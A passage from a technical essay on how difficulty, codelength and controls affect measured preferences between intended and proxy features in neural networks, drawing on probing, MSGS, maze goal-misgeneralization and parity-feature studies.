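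Matching can exaggerate or reverse a preference as well as shrink it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that holding a mediator fixed can weaken, exaggerate or reverse an estimate of a total effect. In its simulated example, adjusting for smoking, which education makes less likely, raised the estimated effect of education on breast cancer risk from 2 percentage points to 13. In the case of goals, suppose the intended feature has half the codelength of the proxy. The learner with a = 0.4 and b = 1 then follows the proxy 43 percent of the time. Matching the codelengths would raise this to 60 percent, turning a slight overall preference for the intended goal into a preference for the proxy.

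The effect of matching codelengths may also depend on the length at which they are matched. Pearl notes that in nonlinear systems a direct effect can depend on the value at which the experimenter holds the mediator. A learner might have no bias between two features that each take 100 bits, but a strong bias toward one of two features that each take 100,000. The ratio is 1 in both cases, so the formula would not capture the difference.

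Averaging percentages over several pairs of features is also misleading, because the average can differ from the percentage for a pair with an intermediate ratio. With a = 0.4 and b = 1, a pair with a ratio of 25 gives 97 percent proxy choices and a matched pair gives 60 percent, for an average of 79 percent. A single pair with a ratio of 5, midway between them on the logarithmic scale, gives 88 percent. Smit and colleagues warn that this property of odds can make an estimate change after adjustment for a variable that is neither a confounder nor a mediator. An experimenter should therefore fit the formula to the separate pairs rather than to their average.

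### Why the residual depends on the measure

The residual preference is whatever the chosen measure of difficulty does not explain, so a different measure gives a different residual. Suppose the learner in the example needs 7.5 times as many training steps to learn the intended feature as the proxy, although the codelengths differ only by a factor of 5. If difficulty is measured in training steps and b is still 1, then a = 2.01 − ln(7.5) ≈ 0, so the residual preference disappears even though the learner has not changed.

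Even codelength alone can give different difficulty ratios depending on the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that when a representation does not fully determine the labels, codelength grows without limit as the dataset grows. Suppose that learning the proxy takes 1,000 bits and learning the intended feature takes 5,000, and that noise adds an unavoidable 0.1 bits per example to both. With 10,000 examples the totals are 2,000 and 6,000 bits, a ratio of 3. With 100,000 examples they are 11,000 and 15,000, a ratio of about 1.4. If the learner's choices stay the same and b = 1, the estimate of a rises from 0.9 to 1.7 only because the experimenter used more data. The paper proposes surplus description length, which subtracts the unavoidable bits and would give a ratio of 5 in this example at either size.

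The measure of difficulty also has to suit the way the model learns. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the features that prevailed over competing features in probes often did not prevail when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. Two features that are equally easy for a probe to learn may therefore differ in difficulty for the model being trained.

Random error in the measurement can create a residual where none exists. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable often leaves a spurious effect. Suppose a learner has no residual preference (a = 0 and b = 1), and an experimenter tests it on many pairs whose codelength ratios centre on 5. If a quarter of the variation in the measured log-ratios is random error, the fitted b falls to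 about 0.75, and a rises to 0.25 × ln(5) = 0.4. The experimenter would predict 60 percent proxy choices for matched features, when the true figure is 50 percent. Selecting pairs that appear matched would give the same wrong answer, because the proxy would actually be a little easier in most of them. More data would not help, since Westfall and Yarkoni found the highest error rates in large samples.

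### Forecasting a choice and explaining it

Someone forecasting what a system will do in deployment needs its total preference, because the system will face goals of unequal difficulty and the reason it follows the proxy does not affect the forecast. Brown and Young, for example, predict an agent's choices from its training history, including how often it reaches neither object, without separating difficulty from other influences. Such forecasts hold only for similar training conditions, which can include the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the features a network prefers shift as its dataset grows.

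The residual preference is the one that matters when explaining a choice by the kind of goal involved. The claim that agents prefer colour to shape implies that they would still prefer colour if shape were just as easy to learn, and the total preference is no evidence of that.

A designer who plans to change the training also needs to know the sensitivity. Suppose the intended feature has five times the codelength of the proxy, and the designer halves it. Proxy choices would fall from 88 to 79 percent for the learner with a = 0.4 and b = 1, but would stay at 88 percent for the learner with a = 2 and b = 0. Pearl makes a similar point about a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The total effect measures how much the drug helps people with their present habits, but a doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs to know the drug's effect both with and without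 it.

### Objections to each view

Those who regard ease as the bias can object that matching can never be complete. Macphail, who argued in the 1980s that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, wrote that there is "no finite catalogue" of contextual variables, and so no way to rule them all out. Nor is there a finite list of the ways one goal can be easier than another. If an experimenter equalized everything that affects learning, the result would be known in advance, as it was for the points in the plane. Any preference that remains after matching might therefore be due to a difficulty nobody has measured yet.

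This objection defeats the idea of a pure preference with all difficulty removed, but a preference that remains after matching on a stated measure can still be informative. If learners chose colour over shape in many tasks with equal codelengths, codelength would not explain the preference, even if some other kind of difficulty later did. The amount of adjustment a learner needs is also informative. Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ mainly in how far experimenters must account for contextual variables before an ability appears. The counterpart for goals is the ratio of intended to proxy codelength at which a learner becomes indifferent, e^(−a/b). With a = 0.4 and b = 1, this ratio is 0.67, so the intended feature's codelength must be a third shorter than the proxy's before the learner chooses each equally often.

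Those who regard difficulty as a confound can object that treating it as the bias itself attributes accidents of the experiment to the learner. For example, an agent that never saw the star would count as biased against stars. Counting only difficulties that arise within the learner answers part of this objection. But the view that difficulty is the bias is still circular unless ease is measured independently of the learner's choices.

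Given such a measure, a should be close to zero for every pair of goals if ease is the whole of the bias. Testing this requires goals matched for difficulty, or a range of difficulties from which to estimate the matched case. Researchers who think ease is the bias therefore need the same experiments as those who think it is a confound. If a residual consistently favoured one kind of goal and was too large to be measurement error, ease on that measure would be only part of the bias.

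## Control runs on each goal alone and control tasks for probes

Training the learner on one goal alone, as a single-goal control, is the most direct way to measure that goal's difficulty without looking at the learner's choices. Researchers use the name "control task" both for this and for a test of probes on random labels, so the two are easy to confuse. The learner should do well on a single-goal control, because a preference between two goals means little if it can't learn one of them. When a probe is tested on random labels, a high score is a bad sign, because it means the probe can memorize labels unrelated to what the model has learned.

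### Comparing learning curves

In the hypothetical room with the red square and the small star, an experimenter would train some agents with a reward only for the star and others with a reward only for the square. The unrewarded mark can be absent or on a random tile. Leaving it out makes the task easier than the real experiment, because there is no second mark to distract the agent. Placing it at random keeps the images comparable, but the agent must also learn to ignore it.

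The experimenter can compare the runs by final performance, by the number of steps to a fixed criterion, or by the whole learning curve. Final performance is the least informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent choosing between two tiles is right with probability 1 − 0.5·e^(−n/τ) after n training steps, where τ is 1,000 for the square and 10,000 for the star:

| Measure | Square alone | Star alone |
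|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 100,000 steps | 100% | 100% |
| Steps to reach 95% | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| Accuracy after 2,300 steps | 95% | 60% |

Both goals reach 100 percent, but the star takes ten times as long. If an agent learned both at these rates in ambiguous training, it would nearly solve the task using the square while still doing little better than guessing with the star.

Counting steps to a criterion reveals this difference but can miss others. An agent might improve steadily on one goal and reach 90 percent after 10,000 steps, but stay at chance on another for 8,000 steps before also reaching 90 percent at step 10,000. The two goals are equal by a 90 percent criterion, but only the first helps the agent early in training. To match them, an experimenter would have to adjust a feature such as the size of a mark and retrain until the learning curves coincide throughout training.

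How closely the two curves must match depends on the size of the preference the experimenter wants to detect. If difficulty is measured in training steps and the sensitivity b is 1, a proxy that takes half as many steps as the intended goal would produce 67 percent proxy choices even with no residual preference. If the intended goal takes only 20 percent more steps than the proxy, the share of proxy choices falls to 55 percent. Finding no significant difference between the curves across a few seeds would not establish a match, because a twofold difference could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

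Even matched curves don't show whether learning one goal slows the learning of the other when a network trains on both.

### Single-feature controls in MSGS

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used single-feature controls to study when language models start to generalize from grammar rather than superficial cues. Its dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), has four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 ambiguous tasks. Another nine tasks are controls, in which only one feature predicts the labels.

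The researchers trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text, and added the public version, trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model on every task. The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on sentences where the two features disagree. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not score well by recognising a template.

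If a model scored below 0.7 on the control for a feature, Warstadt and colleagues excluded its results at that learning rate on all tasks with that feature. They also dropped some features while designing the dataset, such as whether a sentence contains antonyms. Only the public RoBERTa could learn to identify that feature, so testing whether the other models preferred it would have been meaningless.

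To measure the strength of a surface preference, they replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the ambiguous training sentences with ones where the features disagreed, labelled by the linguistic feature:

| Words of pretraining | Controls | Preference in ambiguous training | Counterexamples needed to shift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Poor on two linguistic features | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million | Poor on two linguistic features | Surface | 0.3–1% |
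| 100 million | Mostly near the maximum | Surface | 0.3–1% |
| 1 billion | Mostly near the maximum | Surface | 0.1–0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mostly near the maximum | Often linguistic | Already shifting at 0% |

Models therefore passed the controls long before they preferred the linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, since the model can extract them early.

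The controls rule out the simplest alternative, that the models used surface features because they could not learn the linguistic ones. But they don't show that the two kinds of feature were equally easy to learn. A model that needs 200 examples to learn a feature and one that needs 5,000 can both score near the maximum after fine-tuning on thousands. Pretraining may have kept making the linguistic features easier to learn long after the control scores stopped rising, which would explain why the preference shifted so late. Measuring accuracy after different numbers of fine-tuning examples would help test this explanation.

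Difficulty could explain the differences between surface features. Most of the models ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic feature, even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. *More Room for Language* (2024), which ran MSGS 20 times per feature pair on other models, describes length as the hardest surface feature to detect.

MSGS became widely used through the BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. The challenge's version, described in *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), keeps five of the controls and six of the ambiguous tasks. Small models again did much better on the controls. In *Mini Minds* (2023), models scored above 0.9 on all but one of the controls, and lower on the ambiguous tasks. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the publicly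 released RoBERTa scored 0.24 on MSGS overall, the much larger Llama 2 scored 0.26, and the best entries in two of the challenge's tracks scored 0.47 and 0.58.

These overall scores may be a weaker measure of preference than they seem. The organisers define a task's score as the mean over its subtasks. If this includes the five controls, a model that scored 0.95 on each control and −0.35 on each ambiguous task would also score 0.24 overall, despite clearly preferring surface features. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) reports control and ambiguous tasks separately, which avoids this problem.

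Ambiguous training is still a standard way to study language models. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) extends it to two languages, giving models evidence for the correct grammatical rule only in the first language and testing them in the second.

### Equally valid cues of unequal difficulty

Scimeca and colleagues used a diagonal training set, in which all the cues are equally valid. To measure each cue's complexity, they trained networks on one cue at a time, on images where the other cues varied freely, and looked for the smallest network that could learn the labels with less than 1 percent training error. That network had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even their largest network, with about 273,000 parameters, did not get below 1 percent error.

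This single-goal control measures how difficult each cue is to learn instead of setting a pass threshold. Learning shape took about 15 times as many parameters as learning colour, although a large enough network learned both almost perfectly. The difficulty ranking matches the order in which one of the networks tested, a ResNet, preferred the cues when all four were available. When the researchers removed colour, scale became the preferred cue.

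Scimeca and colleagues use the number of parameters as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Their argument that simple cues take up more of the space of possible weights rests on a theoretical result, that the probability of randomly chosen weights producing a function f is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a > 0 and b are constants. The limit halves each time the complexity grows by 1/a.

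The researchers also took networks that relied on one cue, shifted their weights by a random amount, and retrained them on the diagonal set. Networks that relied on colour kept doing so after the largest shifts, followed by shape, scale and orientation. Shape and scale were in the opposite order in the first measurement, so which of two fairly similar cues is harder can depend on the measure.

The orientation result is also a reason to run such controls before interpreting a contest between cues. If a network can't fully learn orientation even when nothing else predicts the label, its use of colour over orientation is weak evidence of which cue it would use if it could learn both. A cue that a small network can learn may still take many training steps, so network size is an incomplete measure of difficulty.

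### Random labels and selectivity

Researchers can also estimate difficulty by training a probe for each feature. However, high accuracy is ambiguous because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it detects the word "walk", without using any information about grammar in the model's representations.

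Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, and the word kept that label in every context. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorizing its label, so it can do no better than chance on words not in its training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

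They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger ones are far better at memorizing, so their accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

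Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, so a probe can rely on that instead of on a representation of grammar.

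This explanation implies that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, which is a problem for the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example with a probe that adds a learned prompt to a language model. The probe scored 74.48 percent on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had shown the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone.

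*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how control tasks assign labels. A control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for a control task memorizes each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words, which makes the task quite different from the one it is supposed to control for.

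Researchers still use the method, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy. Some now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought will work when patched into the model. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on, averaging 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability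 that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

Neither kind of random label shows that two features are equally difficult. Selectivity is the difference between two final accuracies, so it can hide differences in learning speed just as final accuracy does. If a probe reaches 97 percent on both the intended feature and the proxy, and 71 percent on the control for each, its selectivity is 26 in both cases, even if it needed ten times as many examples for the intended feature. When Hewitt and Liang trained their part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences, selectivity rose, which suggests that the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the random ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes codelength, a measure that takes learning speed into account.

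High selectivity also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. An agent may represent the star clearly and still go to the square.

### Checking that an agent is capable

An agent that fails to reach the intended goal in a conflict test may be pursuing the proxy, or it may be unable to find its way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked which in three grid mazes. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner during training, and the proxy goal is to reach that corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect keys for their own sake.

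The researchers first measured the reward that trained agents earned on levels where the two goals agree. This reward was high in all three mazes, except for agents in the third maze that had never trained on such levels. They then took levels where the goals differ and scored the agents as if the proxy had been the goal, for example by giving a point for reaching the dish. Agents with low scores on the intended goal tended to have high scores on the proxy, so they could still find their way around. In the maze with keys, where a proxy reward is hard to define, the researchers counted the keys that the mouse carried. At most three chests were within reach in these levels, so a mouse with more than three keys had probably collected too many.

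This check rules out general incompetence but doesn't compare the difficulty of the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a single-goal control for the intended goal, since they trained some agents only on levels where the cheese could be anywhere. They had no such control for the proxy because they never used it as a training reward.

In the maze with the dish, the agent receives its image as a stack of grids, called channels, with one channel for the cheese and six identical ones for the dish. The researchers repeated the dish channel to make misgeneralization clearer. With only one channel for each object, training on the cheese alone and training on the dish alone would be the same task with two channels swapped, so the learning curves would differ only by chance.

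With one channel for the dish, agents were fairly robust to misgeneralization, even when few training levels separated the two objects. Adding channels made agents from standard training significantly more likely to misgeneralize. The network, the maze and the rewards were otherwise the same, so much of the preference for the dish came from how the researchers had encoded it. A capability check would not reveal this, because an agent can be equally good at reaching the dish with one channel or six.

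The length of training also affected the results. When the cheese and dish were separated in 0.1 percent of levels, agents from standard training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When they were separated in a smaller share of levels, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough. A conflict test at a single point in training can mislead, and repeating it throughout training would show whether the preference lasts.

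### Controls for a matched agent experiment

An agent experiment that aims to match two goals needs several controls, because each leaves something open:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whole learning curves for each goal alone, over many seeds | One goal being harder or slower to learn by itself | Whether learning one goal slows the other when both are present |
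| Scores on familiar levels and on the proxy goal | Failure through general incompetence | Whether the intended goal was harder |
| Visits to an invisible object | Choices made by accident | Why the agent made the other choices |
| Probes for both goals, with random-label controls | The probe memorizing its answers | Whether the agent uses what it represents, and how hard each goal is to reach |

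The single-goal runs should resemble the ambiguous training as closely as possible, which is easiest when both goals are properties of one object. An experimenter can then reward any yellow object in one run and any line in the other, with the same mazes and distances. This is harder in CoinRun, because rewarding the coin alone requires moving it away from the end of the level, which shortens the agent's route. The coin might then appear easier to learn than the end of the level just because it is closer. Comparing only levels with routes of equal length and similar obstacles would reduce this problem.

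Probes can't replace these runs because, like codelength, they don't measure how hard a goal is to reach. Suppose that a probe can locate the square and the star equally well from the same number of examples, but the star is behind a narrow doorway. An untrained agent wandering at random might reach the square in one episode out of 5 and the star in one out of 50. If it were trained on each goal alone for 1,000 episodes and didn't improve, it would receive about 200 rewards for the square but only 20 for the star. The goals would seem matched from the probe results, but their learning curves would be very different.

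Using both methods helps locate the cause of a difference between the goals. If the learning curves differ but both goals are equally easy to read from the agent's images with probes, the difference probably comes from how hard each goal is to reach or how often the reward arrives. The experimenter could then change the room layout and leave the marks as they are.

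## Synthetic features whose complexity can be set

With synthetic features, researchers can set a goal's difficulty in advance, whereas a control run measures the difficulty of a goal that already exists. The inputs are usually strings of numbers, and the researchers write the rule that places each feature in them. This lets them gradually make one feature harder to learn without changing its predictivity or the other feature.

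### A linear feature against an XOR feature

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single layer of weights can compute, and the other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR). The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so neither bit alone helps predict the result, and a network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR. They define a feature's difficulty by the simplest network that can extract it.

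The hard feature agreed with the label in 90 percent of the training examples, while the easy feature's predictivity was varied from 50 to 100 percent. Tests on data where one feature carried no information measured how much the trained network relied on the other. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it already preferred the easy feature at 80 percent predictivity, when the hard feature was still more predictive.

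They also made images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In untrained networks, a linear probe decoded colour from the upper layers most accurately, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images where two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. Colour became much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less decodable of the two properties became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

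Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability before training, so their explanation of the preference isn't circular. But for the images they measured which properties the trained network represents, not which one it follows when they conflict, and the two can differ. In the experiment with bits, a probe could decode the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was useless for the task, but could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it.

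Hard features also produced less consistent networks. The internal representations of two networks had a similarity of 0.41 when both had learned to classify texture and 0.62 when both had learned to classify shape. An experimenter may therefore need more seeds to characterise a hard feature than an easy one.

### Amplification and nesting

The gap in complexity between a linear feature and an XOR feature is fixed, so an experimenter can't narrow it gradually. Hermann and colleagues built features that can be adjusted continuously. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the proxy and z_t for the intended feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ, so a larger μ makes its sign match the label more often. The rate at which they match, called predictivity, is 90 percent when μ = 1.28.

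The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_t w_t z_t,

where w_s and w_t are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's amplification. Doubling α_s makes the proxy's contribution to the input twice as large without changing how often the proxy is right. The researchers can also vary the feature's nesting, which is the number of random nonlinear layers that they pass its contribution through before adding the two together. A network has to undo these layers to recover the feature.

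To measure the preference, they classified a grid of 900 test points covering combinations of z_s and z_t, and calculated

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_t,i)| ),

where n is the number of points and ŷ_i is the decision for point i, coded as 0 or 1. Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the proxy, −1 for one that uses only the intended feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is then

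bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

The subtraction is necessary because an optimal classifier may also use the proxy. In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the intended feature predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time and the proxy 85 percent, the optimal classifier gives the proxy about two fifths as much weight as the intended feature. A network that used the same relative weights would have a bias of zero.

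When both features were 90 percent predictive, eight-layer networks preferred the more amplified one. If the difference in amplification was large enough, they preferred the proxy even when it was less predictive. When amplification was equal, networks preferred the less deeply nested feature.

Deeper networks had a larger bias when the researchers amplified the proxy 64 times as much as the intended feature and set the proxy's predictivity to 85 percent. Networks with linear units were relatively unbiased, but networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, had a clear bias even with a single hidden layer.

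Hermann and colleagues explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks with a theory of very wide networks with two layers. In this theory, a linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their amplification. For a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

α_s² μ_s² − α_t² μ_t².

The network therefore relies more on whichever feature has the larger product αμ, so higher predictivity can make up for lower amplification. If the intended feature is right 90 percent of the time (μ = 1.28) and the proxy 80 percent (μ = 0.84), the two are balanced when the proxy's amplification is about 1.5 times the intended feature's. The derivation assumes that the data vary little within each class and replaces the ReLU network's kernel with a quadratic approximation, so the balance point may be different in real networks.

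Changing a network's depth can unbalance some pairs of features but not others. Two features with equal predictivity, amplification and nesting are interchangeable, so they should remain matched on average at any depth. If one feature is more predictive and the other more available, the balance depends on how strongly the network responds to availability. If such a pair is balanced in a shallow network, a deeper network would probably favour the more available feature.

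The same manipulations work in images. In the experiment with a circle and a square, size took the place of amplification. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. They found similar effects in a network pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced some of them.

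### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, in which an easy feature suppresses the learning of a harder one, can occur even when both are equally predictive. With cross-entropy loss, each training example changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. Once the network uses the proxy to reach p = 0.99, each example contributes a fiftieth as much to learning other features as it did at the start.

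*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, an early treatment of the problem, gives a limit on how much the network learns about the weaker feature. Suppose *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is right that the weight on the weaker feature grows at most r times as fast as the weight on the stronger one, that both start near zero, and that training stops when every example in a class has a probability of at least 1 − δ. An example with only the weaker feature then gets a probability of at most

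1 / (1 + e^(−r · ln((1 − δ)/δ))).

If training stops at 99 percent and r = 0.1, this limit is only 61 percent, barely above chance. With r = 0.9 it is 98 percent, so features learned at nearly the same speed can both remain usable.

A small change in the data can determine whether starvation occurs. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues show this in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly allows a straight line to separate the classes, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimizer and adding several kinds of regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

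*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tests fully ambiguous training. Some of its features are "slabs", which divide a number line into bands that alternate between the two classes. A feature with more bands needs a classifier with more linear pieces, and the paper measures complexity by the number of pieces. Networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature, even when it had five bands and the others had seven. In another test, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

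Results like these correspond to a large b, the sensitivity to relative difficulty. A small mismatch in difficulty can then produce an almost complete preference for one feature, so an experimenter has to match the features' difficulty very closely before attributing the preference to anything else.

### Parity and staircase functions

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied features whose complexity they could set by a whole number, the degree d. One family consists of parities. If bits take the values +1 and −1, the parity of d bits is their product, so changing any one of them reverses the answer. The other family consists of staircase functions, which are 1 if

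x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, starting with x₁, whereas a parity gives no credit for finding only some of the bits.

In their data, the intended feature always matches the label, while the proxy uses separate bits and matches the label with probability ρ. They trained small networks on a continual supply of new examples and measured how long each took to learn the intended feature. Networks learned it more slowly when the proxy was simpler or more predictive, and even proxies nearly as complex as the intended feature slowed learning considerably. The networks still learned the intended feature eventually, even when the proxy matched the label 99 percent of the time.

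Qiu and colleagues also calculated the size of the delay. Once part of the network makes the best possible use of the proxy, the gradient that teaches the rest of the network the intended feature is multiplied by 4ρ(1 − ρ). This leaves 36 percent of the gradient when ρ is 0.9, and 4 percent when it is 0.99. In ambiguous training, ρ is 1, so no gradient toward the intended feature remains once the network has fully learned the proxy. A slightly easier proxy could therefore have a lasting advantage.

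For parities, they also derived how strongly each feature affects the gradient at the very start of training. If the proxy has degree d_s, the intended feature has degree d_t and the input has n bits in total, the proxy's signal is larger by a factor of roughly

(2ρ − 1) · n^((d_t − d_s)/2).

With 50 bits, ρ = 0.9 and degrees of 4 and 6, this is about 40. Adding 150 irrelevant bits raises it to about 160, although neither feature has changed. The relative difficulty of two parities therefore depends on the rest of the input as well as on their degrees.

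With staircase functions, networks learned the proxy and the intended feature at the same time instead of one after the other. In both families, they mostly used separate groups of units for the two features, and they often kept the proxy after learning the intended feature. A network that passes a conflict test may therefore still contain the proxy.

### A proof for XOR with a linear shortcut

Qiu and colleagues analysed separate stages of training under simplifying assumptions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed the whole of training for a simpler case. The input has d values of +1 or −1, the label is the XOR of two of them, and the proxy is a third value that usually equals the label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

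They prove that the network ends up following the proxy if the share of training examples where the features disagree is small enough, shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grows. The network's accuracy then approaches 100 percent on examples where the features agree and zero where they disagree. This happens even with enough data and training for the network to learn XOR without the proxy.

Early in training, the proxy doesn't suppress the XOR feature, and the weights on both grow by a similar percentage at each step. But the proxy also gets an initial push about √d times larger, or 100 times larger for an input with 10,000 values. Once the network uses the proxy to classify most examples confidently, the growth of the XOR feature becomes exponentially smaller.

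If the share of disagreements stays constant as d grows, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 input values, networks eventually learned XOR when the features disagreed often enough, but they kept the proxy in separate units. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how long the XOR feature takes to overtake an established proxy in a simplified network with a single unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, reducing the share of disagreements from 10 percent to 1 percent makes this take nearly five times as long.

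The theorem implies that a network could pass a single-goal control on XOR and still fail to use XOR when the proxy is present.

### Noisy parities in two architectures

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parities to compare multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with Transformers. An MLP is a plain stack of layers that receives the whole input at once. A Transformer, the architecture of most language models, treats the input as a sequence and learns which positions to combine.

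Each feature is a k-parity, which depends on the parity of k hidden positions in a string of d bits. Paren sets k to half of d, rounded up. With four bits, the hidden positions might be the first and third. The label is then 1 if those two bits differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Input | First and third bits | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1110 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 1011 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
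| 1001 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The learner isn't given the positions that matter. There are six possible pairs of positions in a four-bit string and 924 possible sets of six in a 12-bit string, so a longer string makes the feature less available. Paren sets the predictivity to α by making the feature indicate the wrong label in a fraction 1 − α of examples.

Paren first trained networks on one feature at a time, which amounts to a single-goal control. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reliably learned features of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the MLP learned features of up to 22 bits, but the Transformer did worse than before:

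| Transformer's training | 10 bits | 14 bits | 18 bits | 22 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 examples, 10,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 76% | 51% |
| 80,000 examples, 10,000 steps | 100% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80,000 examples, 100,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The percentages are accuracies on new examples, where 50 percent is chance. More varied data slowed the Transformer's training so much that it ran out of steps.

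These results show that an experimenter has to match features for a particular architecture, dataset and length of training. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, an MLP learns a 10-bit feature and an 18-bit feature perfectly, so the two appear matched by final accuracy. But the Transformer learns the 10-bit feature perfectly and the 18-bit one not at all. With ten times as many steps, the Transformer learns both.

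Noise affected the architectures in the opposite way. MLPs often memorized the wrong labels in noisy data, while Transformers were better at finding the underlying parity. Paren concludes that Transformers are more sensitive than MLPs to a feature's size and less sensitive to its noise. So if an MLP is equally likely to learn a short, noisy feature or a long, reliable one, a Transformer would probably learn the short one.

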